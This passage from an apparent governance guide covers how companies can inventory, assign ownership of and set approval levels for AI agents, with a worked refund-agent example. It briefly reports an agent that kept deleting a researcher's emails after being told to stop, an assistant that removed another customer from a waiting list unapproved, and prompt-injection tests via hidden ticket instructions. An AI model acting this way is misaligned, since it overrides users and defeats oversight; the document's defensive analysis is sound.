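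IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and updated it on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update added case studies and advice on third-party agents, multi-agent systems and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily). More than 60 organisations gave feedback, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. Their feedback makes the advice more likely to be workable, but it doesn't show that following the advice prevents losses. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that the framework is not binding, even in Singapore.

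The agentic profile from the University of California, Berkeley is the closest match for a company that already organises its work under Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) describes a 67-page document by six authors, who argue that approaches centred on the model cannot deal adequately with agents. The six agencies want companies to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. The two positions are compatible in practice, because the retailer's security team can manage the agent's accounts like any others and use the profile for new questions, such as how much independence to give the agent. The Berkeley profile applies the AI RMF but is not a NIST document, so a contract that requires "NIST's profile for agents" would refer to something that doesn't exist.

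OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published a top ten list of risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The first three are hijacking of an agent's goal, misuse of its tools, and abuse of its identity and privileges. The retailer can test for these with, respectively, a ticket that contains hidden instructions, a request for a refund far above the price, and an attempt to use the agent's credentials for something other than refunds. The list is short enough for a small team to use in a week, but testing against all ten risks does not ensure that someone at the company is accountable for the agent.

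Certification, unlike guidance, involves an audit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, lets an outside auditor certify an organisation's management system for AI: its policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews. The certificate is weak evidence of whether one agent can overpay a customer, and its scope may leave out the product a buyer cares about. AIUC-1, first published in 2025, covers agents themselves and combines an audit with technical tests. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to care about real losses but also a commercial interest in the standard's adoption.

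| Document | Issuer and date | Status, December 2026 | Mainly for | Use for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSAiS, now COSIS | NIST, August 2025 (concept paper) | No agent draft | Users and developers of AI | None yet |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | NIST, December 2025 | Preliminary draft | Security teams | A place in the existing security programme |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST, February 2026 | Continuing programme | Industry and standards bodies | Early notice of new standards |
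| *Careful adoption* | Six agencies, May 2026 | Published, voluntary | Developers, vendors and operators | Controls, and questions for vendors |
| Singapore's framework | IMDA, January 2026 | Updated May 2026, voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents | An order of work |
| Agentic profile | UC Berkeley, February 2026 | Published, voluntary | Developers and deployers | Detail for AI RMF outcomes |
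| Top 10 for agentic applications | OWASP, December 2025 | Published, voluntary | Builders and testers | Test cases |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, December 2023 | Published, open to certification | Any organisation that makes or uses AI | Proof of a management system |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC, 2025 | Published, open to certification | Mostly companies that sell agents | Outside tests of a vendor's agent |

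The incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers.

### What respondents asked NIST for

NIST's request for information on agent security closed on 9 March 2026. The Technology Policy Institute's summary of the responses suggests that many respondents wanted more detail on NIST's existing guidance, such as its digital identity guidelines, and controls that don't depend on the model refusing.

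Technology trade associations usually argue that such guidance should stay voluntary, partly because the technology changes quickly. The Model Context Protocol changed how calls work in July 2026, and a regulation that specified the old format would now get in the way of better security. The associations also argue that one mandatory rule would treat an agent that books meeting rooms like one that pays out money, and that companies operating in many countries need standards that work in all of them.

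These arguments are strongest against detailed technical rules and weaker against a simple duty to keep a log or name a responsible person, because neither duty depends on a protocol. Voluntary guidance also does little about a company that doesn't want to spend the money to follow it, and the customer who doesn't get the $60 had no say in that decision.

NIST cannot impose rules on private companies. How others use its documents after publication matters more to a deployer. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions to take part early, before the new agent standards "influence procurement requirements and supervisory actions". That influence is a prediction, but older voluntary standards have come to affect procurement and supervision in this way.

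### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Voluntary standards most commonly become binding through a contract. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is a private document, but banks' agreements with merchants make it binding on nearly every business that takes cards. If the refund agent can see full card numbers, the retailer must treat it as one of the systems the standard covers. Similarly, a large customer could require its suppliers to follow the AI RMF or hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The supplier must then do whatever the contract requires, so vague wording such as "aligned with NIST" is risky for both sides. A good clause gives the document's title, version and date, and lists the evidence the supplier must provide. It should also specify what happens when NIST's draft successor replaces version 1.0 of the AI RMF.

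A company's public claims can also bind it. If it tells customers it follows the AI RMF when it doesn't, it may be deceiving them, and the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices.

Governments can make guidance binding through their purchasing contracts. A federal agency, for example, can write controls from Special Publication 800-53 into a contract, and the supplier has to meet them or lose the work. Suppliers often pass these terms on to their subcontractors, so a software company with no government customers may still have to meet them.

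Some US states give companies that follow a recognised framework an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim if the company proves the necessary facts. Since November 2018, Ohio has offered one against certain data-breach lawsuits. To qualify, a company needs a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework, such as Special Publication 800-53. The defence could help the retailer if someone used the agent to steal customer records, but not in a dispute over a wrongly refused refund.

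A Texas AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026 provides a defence for a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI framework. The law's prohibitions are narrow, covering matters such as intentional discrimination and the manipulation of people into self-harm, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. Few ordinary mistakes by a refund agent would violate the law, so a company would rarely need the defence for them.

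Colorado's 2024 AI law went further by naming both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 in a defence for companies that find and correct violations. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 while it debated changes, so a company should confirm the current text before relying on it. In all these states the company has to prove it followed the framework, and a policy document without test results or logs would be weak proof.

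### When the EU AI Act reaches an agent

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates AI systems according to what they are for. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, whether or not the system is an agent. The refund agent is not high-risk, because refunding customers is not on the Act's list of such uses. Hiring is on the list, so an agent that filters job applications or evaluates candidates normally counts as high-risk, as does one that helps decide promotions or dismissals.

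A company can cross this line without noticing. Suppose the ticketing vendor's embedded agent starts assigning tickets to support staff. The Act's high-risk rules probably don't apply if the agent assigns tickets in the order they arrive, but they probably do if it assigns them according to each person's past behaviour, because the Act's high-risk list includes allocating work based on individual behaviour or personal traits.

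An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that only books interviews might qualify. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate personal aspects such as their performance or reliability. Ranking candidates from their CVs will usually be profiling.

The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and must tell candidates when the system helps make decisions about them. The provider, the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, has much heavier duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment before release.

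A deployer can become a provider by accident. If a company sets up a general assistant to rank job applicants when the supplier never intended it for hiring, the company has changed the assistant's purpose to a high-risk one, and the Act treats the company as the provider. This is most likely to happen with the general assistants that employees connect to business software, because the same connection serves both harmless and high-risk requests. A company can easily write a rule against using them to assess candidates, but it also needs a way to notice when people ignore the rule.

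The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The duties already apply unless that postponement has become law, so an employer should check the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, before relying on the later date. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them forbids most systems that infer employees' emotions at work, including an agent that reads a support worker's mood from a video call.

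Part of the Act still applies to the refund agent if it serves customers in the EU. The retailer built the agent and uses it under its own name, so the retailer is its provider. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know it is one, unless that is obvious. A one-line notice at the top of the agent's replies would probably be enough. The Act can also apply to a company outside the EU if the use of its system's output in the EU affects people there, so a US employer that screens applicants with AI for a job in Lisbon should not assume that it is exempt.

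### Existing duties on money and personal data

US law on company accounts already applies to the refund agent if the retailer's shares are publicly traded. Since 1977, such companies have had to keep internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". The retailer's written rule that the agent may refund up to $500 is a general authorisation, which covers 196 refunds a day. A person approves each of the other four, which is specific authorisation. If nobody in management approved the rule, the company could have trouble showing that anyone authorised those 196 refunds.

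The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also required managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. Refunds reduce reported revenue, so the agent may fall within that assessment if the refunds total enough to matter. Auditors would then want to know who can change the agent's instructions, just as they now ask who can change the accounting software. A private company has neither duty under these laws, though its lenders may ask similar questions.

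The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to keep personal data secure. They also need a lawful reason to use the data, must use no more of it than their purpose requires, and must have a contract with any supplier that processes it on their behalf. For an agent, those suppliers may include the company that runs the language model. It would be hard to justify letting an agent read a customer's entire history to settle a question about one lamp, given the limit on use.

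The regulation also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rejecting a job applicant almost certainly meets that threshold, though refusing a $60 refund may not. Having a person make the final decision does not always avoid the restriction. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A hiring agent's ranking could be treated the same way if recruiters almost always follow it. France's data protection regulator has published a note on agents and personal data, and Inside Global Tech lists British and Spanish regulators among others that have commented.

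US duties vary by state. California's rules on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. An ordinary shop refund is not a significant decision under these rules, but the state's general privacy law may still cover the retailer's customer data.

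### A selection rule for three deployers

A mid-size US firm with an agent like the retailer's should first read its contracts with customers, banks and software vendors, then check state privacy law and, if it is publicly traded, its accounting controls. It can then organise the work under the AI RMF, take its controls from *Careful adoption*, and use the OWASP list to design tests. It can leave ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 until a customer or insurer asks for them. If it buys the agent, it should ask the vendor for evidence about the product and not accept a certificate for the vendor's management system instead.

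An EU employer that uses an agent in hiring should start with the law. It should write down exactly what the agent does to applications, decide whether that is high-risk, and confirm that the supplier intended the product for hiring. It should then work out its data protection duties, including whether the agent's ranking counts as a decision. Singapore's framework is a reasonable guide to the practical work after that, since it is written for deployers and covers automation bias. Neither the framework nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that the employer has complied with the AI Act. If the employer can't establish when the Act's duties take effect, it is safer to act as if they are already in force.

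A federal contractor has the least freedom because its contract sets most of its requirements. A contractor that runs a system for an agency will usually have to meet controls from NIST Special Publication 800-53, and it can adapt those to the agent without waiting for COSIS. One that handles sensitive but unclassified defence information will usually have to follow a related NIST publication, 800-171. The Pentagon's certification programme for that standard was due to enter its second phase on 10 November 2026, with outside assessments for many new contracts. Defence contracts also set security requirements for any outside cloud service that handles such information, and these can apply to the service that runs the agent's model. An employee who connects a general assistant to a project folder could therefore put the company in breach before the agent changes any records.

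## Listing every agent and naming who answers for it

A company cannot apply any of these rules to an agent it doesn't know it has. For agents, the inventory in GOVERN 1.6 can be a register with one entry per agent, recording what the agent may do and who answers for it. This register and the separate risk register, which lists things that could go wrong, should refer to each other. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, recommends using technology risk registers as input to the enterprise's overall risk profile. At the retailer, the executives who review fraud and theft would then also see that software can pay out up to $500 without approval.

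### Where to look

No single system lists all of a company's agents, so someone has to search several and compare the results.

The identity provider, the system staff use to log in to the company's other software, is a good place to start listing agents. Microsoft's can give an agent its own identity, and Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains how to filter the sign-in log for agents. According to Microsoft, anyone with a user account can view the agent identities, so the person building the register doesn't need an administrator role to begin. But an agent that uses an API key for the payments tool never signs in through the identity provider, and an assistant that uses an employee's credentials appears in the log as the employee.

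Embedded agents are more likely to appear in each SaaS product's administration console, so the retailer would have to check at least three consoles, those for the customer database, the ticketing tool and the payments tool.

Unapproved general assistants usually appear in the list of connected apps. Systems such as Google Workspace, Google's email and document service, record which outside applications employees have connected to their work accounts and what access each one has. Expense records show subscriptions bought on a company card, but not free tools. Asking staff also helps, and they will answer more honestly if they don't expect to lose the tool the same day.

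The retailer should register each item these searches find, remove it, or note that it isn't an agent. In doubtful cases, it could register anything in which a model can trigger a write action.

### What an entry contains

The New South Wales government's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (Digital NSW, 2025) calls for each agent to have a named owner from the start. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a fuller set of minimum requirements for small and medium-sized companies, including a business owner, a technical owner, a statement of purpose, the agent's permissions and a kill switch. They also suggest a one-page charter listing allowed and forbidden actions. They acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in real companies, but a small team could fill in most of it in an afternoon.

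The refund agent's entry might look like this, with people's names in place of the job titles:

| Field | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide refund requests that arrive as support tickets, pay those that are due, and reply |
| Business owner | Head of customer service, with a named deputy |
| Technical owner | Lead engineer for support systems, with a named deputy |
| Systems | Customer database, ticketing tool, payments tool |
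| Permitted actions | Read tickets, customer records, payments and earlier refunds; refund up to $500; refund more once a person approves; reply to tickets and close them |
| Forbidden actions | Edit customer records; refund anyone other than the customer on the ticket |
| Data | Names, contact details, orders and refunds; no full card numbers |
| Credentials | One access token per tool, with its expiry date and the administrator who granted it |
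| Versions | Current model, standing instructions and tool descriptions |
| Who can stop it | Any shift supervisor |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the model, a tool or the $500 limit changes |
| End date | 30 June 2027, unless the business owner renews it |

The business owner decides what the agent is for and whether the company still needs it. The technical owner keeps it working and looks after its credentials. Microsoft's identity system divides the roles the same way, but calls the business owner the "sponsor" and the technical owner the "owner". It requires a sponsor for every agent identity, while an owner is optional. A company that copies Microsoft's owners into its own "business owner" column will list the technical owners by mistake.

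The credentials field should describe each token but never contain it, because otherwise anyone who could read the register could also use the payments tool.

The versions field is less common. *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (Quessada-Vial, 2026) points out that governance frameworks describe what to document but provide no common format for an agent's prompts, models and tools. It proposes a separate version history for each, and a record of which ones depend on which. A small retailer can manage with a date and a version number, so that if the agent starts paying the wrong people, the technical owner can see whether someone changed its instructions the day before.

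### No entry, no credentials

A register has little effect unless something depends on it. If an agent can't get access without an entry, its team has a reason to complete the form. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend denying access to any agent or cryptographic key missing from a trusted registry. They also recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are actually running. At the retailer, the administrator who grants access to the payments tool would ask for the register entry first and set the token to expire no later than the entry's end date.

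The rule works only if the company controls who can issue credentials, and employees can often issue them without asking anyone. This contributed to a 2026 break-in at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. A small AI company, Context.ai, had offered a standalone product whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Context's *Security Update* (2026) states that Vercel was not a customer, but at least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have permitted this. An intruder in Context's systems probably stole the resulting token and used it to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's account, moved into Vercel's own systems and decrypted some customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys.

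The harm in this case came from a token the company hadn't issued, for a tool it hadn't bought, and not from an agent misbehaving. A list of approved suppliers would not have included Context, but a list of connected apps could have. Vercel advised other Google Workspace administrators to check theirs for the same app. The more reliable fix is a setting that requires an administrator's approval before employees can give outside applications access to company data. Administrators then need to answer requests quickly, because an employee who waits three weeks for a decision may copy the data into a personal account instead.

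The rule also weakens when owners leave. Microsoft's documentation describes an automatic transfer of sponsorship to the departing sponsor's manager. According to Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios*, this happens without notifying anyone unless the company has set up workflows to do so. The consultancy Simform maintains instead that sponsorship transfers only through such a workflow. The security vendor Semperis warns that deleting a sponsor's account can leave an agent with no sponsor. If the account is only disabled, the agent still appears to have a sponsor and is missing from Microsoft's count of unmanaged agents.

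A company should test its own system before relying on any of these accounts. It can compare the register each month with the personnel department's list of leavers. Microsoft's *Admins can manage agents at scale with bulk lifecycle actions* describes a way to reassign many ownerless agents to managers at once, which fills the empty fields quickly. But a manager who inherits eleven agents may not know what any of them does, so the retailer should treat each transfer as temporary until the new owner accepts it.

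Vendors can bypass the rule entirely, because an embedded agent may need no new credentials from the customer. Topedia's *Microsoft enables Copilot in SharePoint by default on all SharePoint sites* (2026) reports that Microsoft changed the default for an agent in SharePoint, its document-sharing system, in mid-June 2026. The agent had been off on every site unless an administrator turned it on, and after the change it was on everywhere unless an administrator turned it off. Google (2025) made Workspace Studio, its tool for building agents, on or off by default according to each organisation's existing preference for new products, which an administrator may have chosen years earlier with calendar features in mind. UC Today's *Is Google Workspace Studio's Rollout Already Ahead of Your Governance Policy?* (2026) reports that the tool lets any employee build agents on company data without the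 IT department's approval.

An agent that is on by default isn't necessarily dangerous. Microsoft gives administrators a pre-installed agent that can manage users and licences, but says they must explicitly confirm every write action. The retailer still has to know that such an agent exists before it can judge the safeguard, so it should make one person responsible for reading vendors' notices and adding new agents to the register before they go live.

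### When the agent pays the wrong customer

Suppose a customer named Martin phones about a broken lamp. A support employee opens a ticket for her refund but leaves out the order number. Two customers named Martin bought the lamp, and the AI agent pays $60 to the wrong one. Nobody approves the payment, since it is below $500, and the payments tool accepts it because the agent's token permits refunds.

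People who ask who is responsible may want to know who has to explain the mistake and put it right (operational accountability), who owes money for it (legal liability), or who could have prevented it. The answers often differ:

| Party | Operational accountability | Legal liability | Ability to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business owner | Gets the right customer paid, explains the error, decides whether the agent keeps running | Normally falls on the company, not on the owner personally | High: could have required an order number for every refund |
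| Employee who asked | Gives a clear request and reports the mistake on noticing it | Normally none toward the customer | Some: could have added the order number |
| Administrator who granted access | Grants what the register allows and no more | Normally none toward the customer | High if the payments tool can tie refunds to the ticket's customer, low if it can't |
| SaaS vendor | Keeps the tool working as described and supplies records | Toward the retailer, as the contract provides | Low, unless the tool returned the wrong record |
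| Model developer | Documents known weaknesses and announces new versions | Toward the retailer, as the contract provides | Low in this case, though better models may make such errors rarer |

In the United Kingdom, a business is responsible to its customers for an agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent, according to the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). A business that breaks consumer protection law may have to pay a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and compensate the consumers it harmed. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the law it explains is. One wrong $60 refund would probably not attract a large fine, but a retailer that let the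 agent repeat the mistake for months would be in a much weaker position, because the regulator expects businesses to monitor their agents and correct problems quickly.

The guidance does not divide the loss between the retailer and its suppliers, or among the retailer's own staff. That division depends heavily on the facts. The register forbids refunds to anyone other than the customer on the ticket. If the administrator could have enforced that limit in the payments tool but forgot to, much of the fault is theirs. If the tool offers no such limit and the business owner launched the agent anyway, the owner accepted the risk. The employee who left out the order number made an ordinary mistake that a well-designed process should catch, so treating it as the main cause would be unfair and not very useful.

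The person who makes a request often has a small share of the responsibility for what an agent does. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes press reports of an Australian case in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. It was reasonable for the user to want a place in a class, but whoever ran the booking system was better placed to prevent the harm, by refusing changes to other people's bookings.

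Accountability is harder to trace when several agents handle the same refund. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) observe in *Who Governs the Machine?* that companies rarely assign accountability explicitly in chains of agents. The register can at least name one business owner for the whole refund process, so that the owners of its parts don't pass a customer's complaint among themselves.

If the payments vendor had supplied the agent, the retailer would still have to answer to the customer, but it would have fewer ways to prevent the mistake. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an organisation and a vendor in this position as "jointly deploying one agent". The organisation has authority over how it uses the agent, but the vendor may have to carry out some of the controls. The retailer therefore needs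 the vendor to commit to those controls in writing.

### What to ask of vendors

The contract should require notice of any new agent, any new write action by an existing agent and any change of model supplier. Microsoft published *Anthropic models will be available by default in Copilot experiences* (2025) on 8 December 2025, and the change took effect on 7 January 2026. Thirty days over the year-end holidays is little time to review new data terms and repeat tests. The retailer could ask for sixty days' notice and for new agents to stay off until it turns them on. Vendors can evidently keep features off by default, since Microsoft did so with the Anthropic models for customers in the European Union and the United Kingdom.

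An off switch may cover less than its label suggests. From December 2025, Microsoft's embedded agents Researcher and Analyst remained available to licensed users even if an administrator had disabled Copilot agents, according to Microsoft's *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025). Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System* announced a control that blocked an agent in the Copilot Chat assistant but not in SharePoint, OneDrive or Teams. A contract should therefore list the agents and products that each switch covers. After using a switch, the retailer should try to run the agent to check it has stopped.

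The retailer also needs access to the vendor's logs, which may be the only evidence of whether a person or an embedded agent changed an account. The retailer should be able to search and copy the logs without going through the vendor's support staff. The vendor should keep them for at least as long as customers can dispute a refund.

How soon a customer learns of an incident depends heavily on what triggers the vendor's duty to notify. Context discovered the intrusion in March 2026 and informed one customer it had identified as affected. It connected the token theft to Vercel only on 19 April, after Vercel supplied information. A clause that requires notice to "affected customers" can therefore lead to a long delay even if the vendor acts in good faith. The retailer should ask for prompt notice of any break-in to systems that hold its tokens, even if the vendor hasn't confirmed that they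 were misused. Vercel had no contract with Context, so no clause would have helped it, which is another reason to find unapproved tools early.

The retailer can compare the vendor's liability cap with a plausible loss. If a vendor's fault sent a full day's 200 refunds, at $60 each, to the wrong people, the direct loss would be $12,000, plus the staff time to deal with up to 400 customers. A cap of a few months' subscription fees might not cover it. The retailer should also check whether the terms treat an agent's actions as the retailer's own, since that could leave it with the whole loss.

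A small retailer probably can't renegotiate a large vendor's standard terms, but it can read them, switch off agents it can't monitor, and keep refunds in the product that gives it the most control. Larger customers have more room to negotiate, especially near a renewal date.

Assurance reports can support a vendor's promises. The most common kind for SaaS vendors is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines the company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, usually several months or more. The reader should check that the report's description of the system includes the agent. A Type 2 report for the year to June 2026 does not cover an agent the vendor launched in July. It also helps to check whether the auditor examined the model supplier, which tests the vendor failed, and which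 controls customers are expected to operate themselves. Buyers often overlook these customer controls, which may include reviewing who has access.

### Whether a named owner makes a difference

A named owner can easily be a formality. The refund agent makes 25 refunds an hour, and its owner, the head of customer service, will see very few of them. Even an hour a day spent reading all 200 would allow only 18 seconds for each. If the owner also can't stop the agent, listing their name in the register does little except give the company someone to blame.

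The objection is true of many owners, so organizations must give owners authority, information and time along with the title.

Authority means the owner can stop the agent without first persuading someone else. According to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, a sponsor can disable an agent's identity but can't enable it again. This is sensible, because a worried business owner can act at once, and someone with technical responsibility has to agree before the agent restarts. The retailer would need to check that disabling the identity also stops refunds, because a separate API key for the payments tool might still work. The owner should also be able to refuse a launch or lower the $500 limit.

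The business owner needs to see the day's refund total, complaints, reversed payments, and recent changes to the model or instructions, in a form that a non-engineer can use. A business owner who gets these figures only from the technical owner should sometimes check them directly against the payments tool.

The owner can limit the review to an hour a day by reading a random sample of 20 of the day's 200 refunds, at three minutes each. If two of the 200 are wrong, the sample has about a 19 percent chance of including at least one. Over five such days the chance rises to about 65 percent. Sampling will therefore probably miss a particular wrong payment, but it is a reasonable way to notice a recurring fault within a week or two. In the Competition and Markets Authority's refund example, someone with appropriate experience also regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers. The owner's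 manager has to count the daily hour as part of the job, and the deputy needs the same access for days when the owner is away.

If the head of customer service can't have these powers, the company should name someone who can. With some embedded agents, nobody at the company can see or stop individual actions, and the company can only stop using the product. The owner should then be the executive who can end the contract, and the register should state that the company has no other way to stop the agent.

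## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The refund agent makes 1,000 write actions a day, and its business owner must decide which of them a person should approve. The AI RMF calls for defined human oversight but gives no method for choosing which actions need approval. Human approval, a person's decision to allow or refuse a particular action before it happens, takes staff time and keeps customers waiting. In recent experiments, reviewers also approved many requests they should have refused.

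### Sorting actions into four levels

The owner can ask four questions about each action. Can staff undo it completely, and soon enough? How much harm would it do if it were a mistake? Who would be harmed? Does it send anything outside the company, such as money, a message or personal data?

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact alone. That would understate the harm of wrongly refusing a refund if impact is measured by the retailer's losses, because the retailer can reverse the refusal and loses nothing by it. The customer is still out $60 and may not know how to complain. It also matters whether an action reaches someone outside the company. Staff can quietly correct a note on a ticket, but a customer who has been promised a refund will expect it.

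The answers lead to four levels:

- Act freely, if a mistake would be trivial or staff could undo it before it hurt anyone.
- Act and notify, if a mistake would cost something but the company could put it right afterwards.
- Ask first, if the harm could be large or is hard to estimate, and a correction might come too late.
- Never, if the agent's job doesn't require the action and misuse could be serious.

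| Action | Can staff undo it? | Harm if wrong | Who bears it | Leaves the company? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the payment on the ticket | Nothing to undo | Very small | Customer | No | Act freely |
| Ask the customer for an order number | No | A minute's trouble | Customer | Yes | Act freely |
| Close an answered ticket | Yes | A short delay | Customer | No | Act freely |
| Refund $60 to the card that paid | Sometimes | $60 | Retailer | Yes | Act and notify |
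| Refuse a $60 refund | Yes, if the customer appeals | $60 | Customer | Yes | Act and notify |
| Refund $900 | Sometimes | $900 | Retailer | Yes | Ask first |
| Refuse a $900 refund | Yes, if the customer appeals | $900 | Customer | Yes | Ask first |
| Refund when two customers match the ticket | Sometimes | The refund, and an unpaid customer | Both | Yes | Ask first |
| Reply to a customer who reports an injury | No | Hard to estimate | Both | Yes | Ask first |
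| Change a customer's address | Yes | Parcels sent to a stranger | Customer | No | Never |
| Refund someone other than the customer on the ticket | Sometimes | The whole refund | Retailer | Yes | Never |
| Raise its own refund limit | Yes | Any number of large refunds | Retailer | No | Never |

The "two customers" rule would have stopped the $60 from going to the wrong Martin. Each notice can be one line in a daily list, since nobody would read nearly 200 separate messages.

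The software should check the "never" rules first and then the rules that let the agent act. Any action that neither set covers goes to a person, so one that nobody thought of, such as offering store credit, waits for approval. The rules also need to total the refunds on each order, because an agent could otherwise pay $900 as two refunds of $450. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with data. A user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both allowed, but sending the file would share data the user prohibited the agent from sending.

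It is tempting to make an agent ask first for almost every action, because this postpones the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people write standing rules for a simulated assistant, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules. They later approved two thirds of the assistant's requests to do things that went beyond its task.

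The agent should not decide which level applies. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Another language model isn't a dependable judge either. Yan had one classify software tools by what they could do, and in a simulation, a "never" rule based on its labels missed 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked. The retailer's agent uses only three tools, so staff can classify their functions by hand and have ordinary code apply the rules.

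### What each design costs in staff time

There are several ways to use people's judgement, and they take very different amounts of time:

| Design | Decisions a day | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every write | 1,000 | 30 seconds | 8.3 hours |
| Approve one plan per ticket | 500 | 30 seconds | 4.2 hours |
| Approve the 4 large refunds and 26 other flagged writes | 30 | 2 minutes | 1 hour |
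| Review a random sample of refunds afterwards | 20 | 3 minutes | 1 hour |
| Hard limits with no person involved | 0 | None | None |

Approving every write would occupy more than one full-time employee, even with no breaks. The estimate of 30 seconds per approval is realistic. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 33 seconds when the request explained the action's consequences, and 16 seconds when it was a bare prompt. Requiring approval for every write makes sense during an agent's first few days, or for an agent that makes ten writes a day.

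With a plan, the reviewer decides on the refund and the reply together. Plans are most useful for batches. If an employee asks an assistant to refund forty customers who complained, a reviewer can check one list of names and amounts, with a total. However, the agent may learn something halfway through that makes the plan wrong. The software therefore has to hold the agent to the approved amounts and recipients, and require new approval for any change to them.

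The business owner's daily review of 20 sampled refunds can't prevent a bad refund, but it doesn't delay customers, and the reviewer can see the outcome, including any complaint. It suits small refunds, where the company can afford an occasional error.

Hard limits work at any hour and however fast the agent acts. They can block a refund larger than what the customer paid, though they can't establish whether a lamp was really broken. Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic gate that tracked where data came from and blocked any action that broke the user's policy or that it couldn't assess. Across 240 simulated attacks on two small models, the agents carried out 110 harmful actions without the gate and 13 with it. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 214 to 206 out of 240. When the gate's record of the agent's actions was incomplete, only 77 percent of legitimate tasks finished.

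Limits can also reduce the number of approval requests. According to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), letting the company's coding agent, Claude Code, act without asking inside a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84 percent. A sandbox is an area closed off from the rest of the computer.

The retailer should probably combine three of these designs: hard limits for the "never" rows, approval for the 30 flagged writes, and a daily sample of the other refunds. That takes two hours of staff time a day. Approval requests would arrive about every 16 minutes, so someone has to be on duty to answer them. If nobody answers, the action should wait or pass to a member of staff, and never go ahead by default.

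### How reliably people catch an agent's errors

People who are asked to approve too many requests stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In NIST's August 2026 post on agents and identity, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo compare it to an attack on logins. Many services send a prompt to the user's phone to confirm each login. An attacker who has stolen a password can trigger these prompts repeatedly until the user taps "approve" to make them stop. People develop the same habit when an agent asks too often, even without an attacker. The log then records that a person authorised a payment that nobody properly considered, which is arguably worse for accountability than no approval at all.

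Some users turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The sample contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often approval prevented damage.

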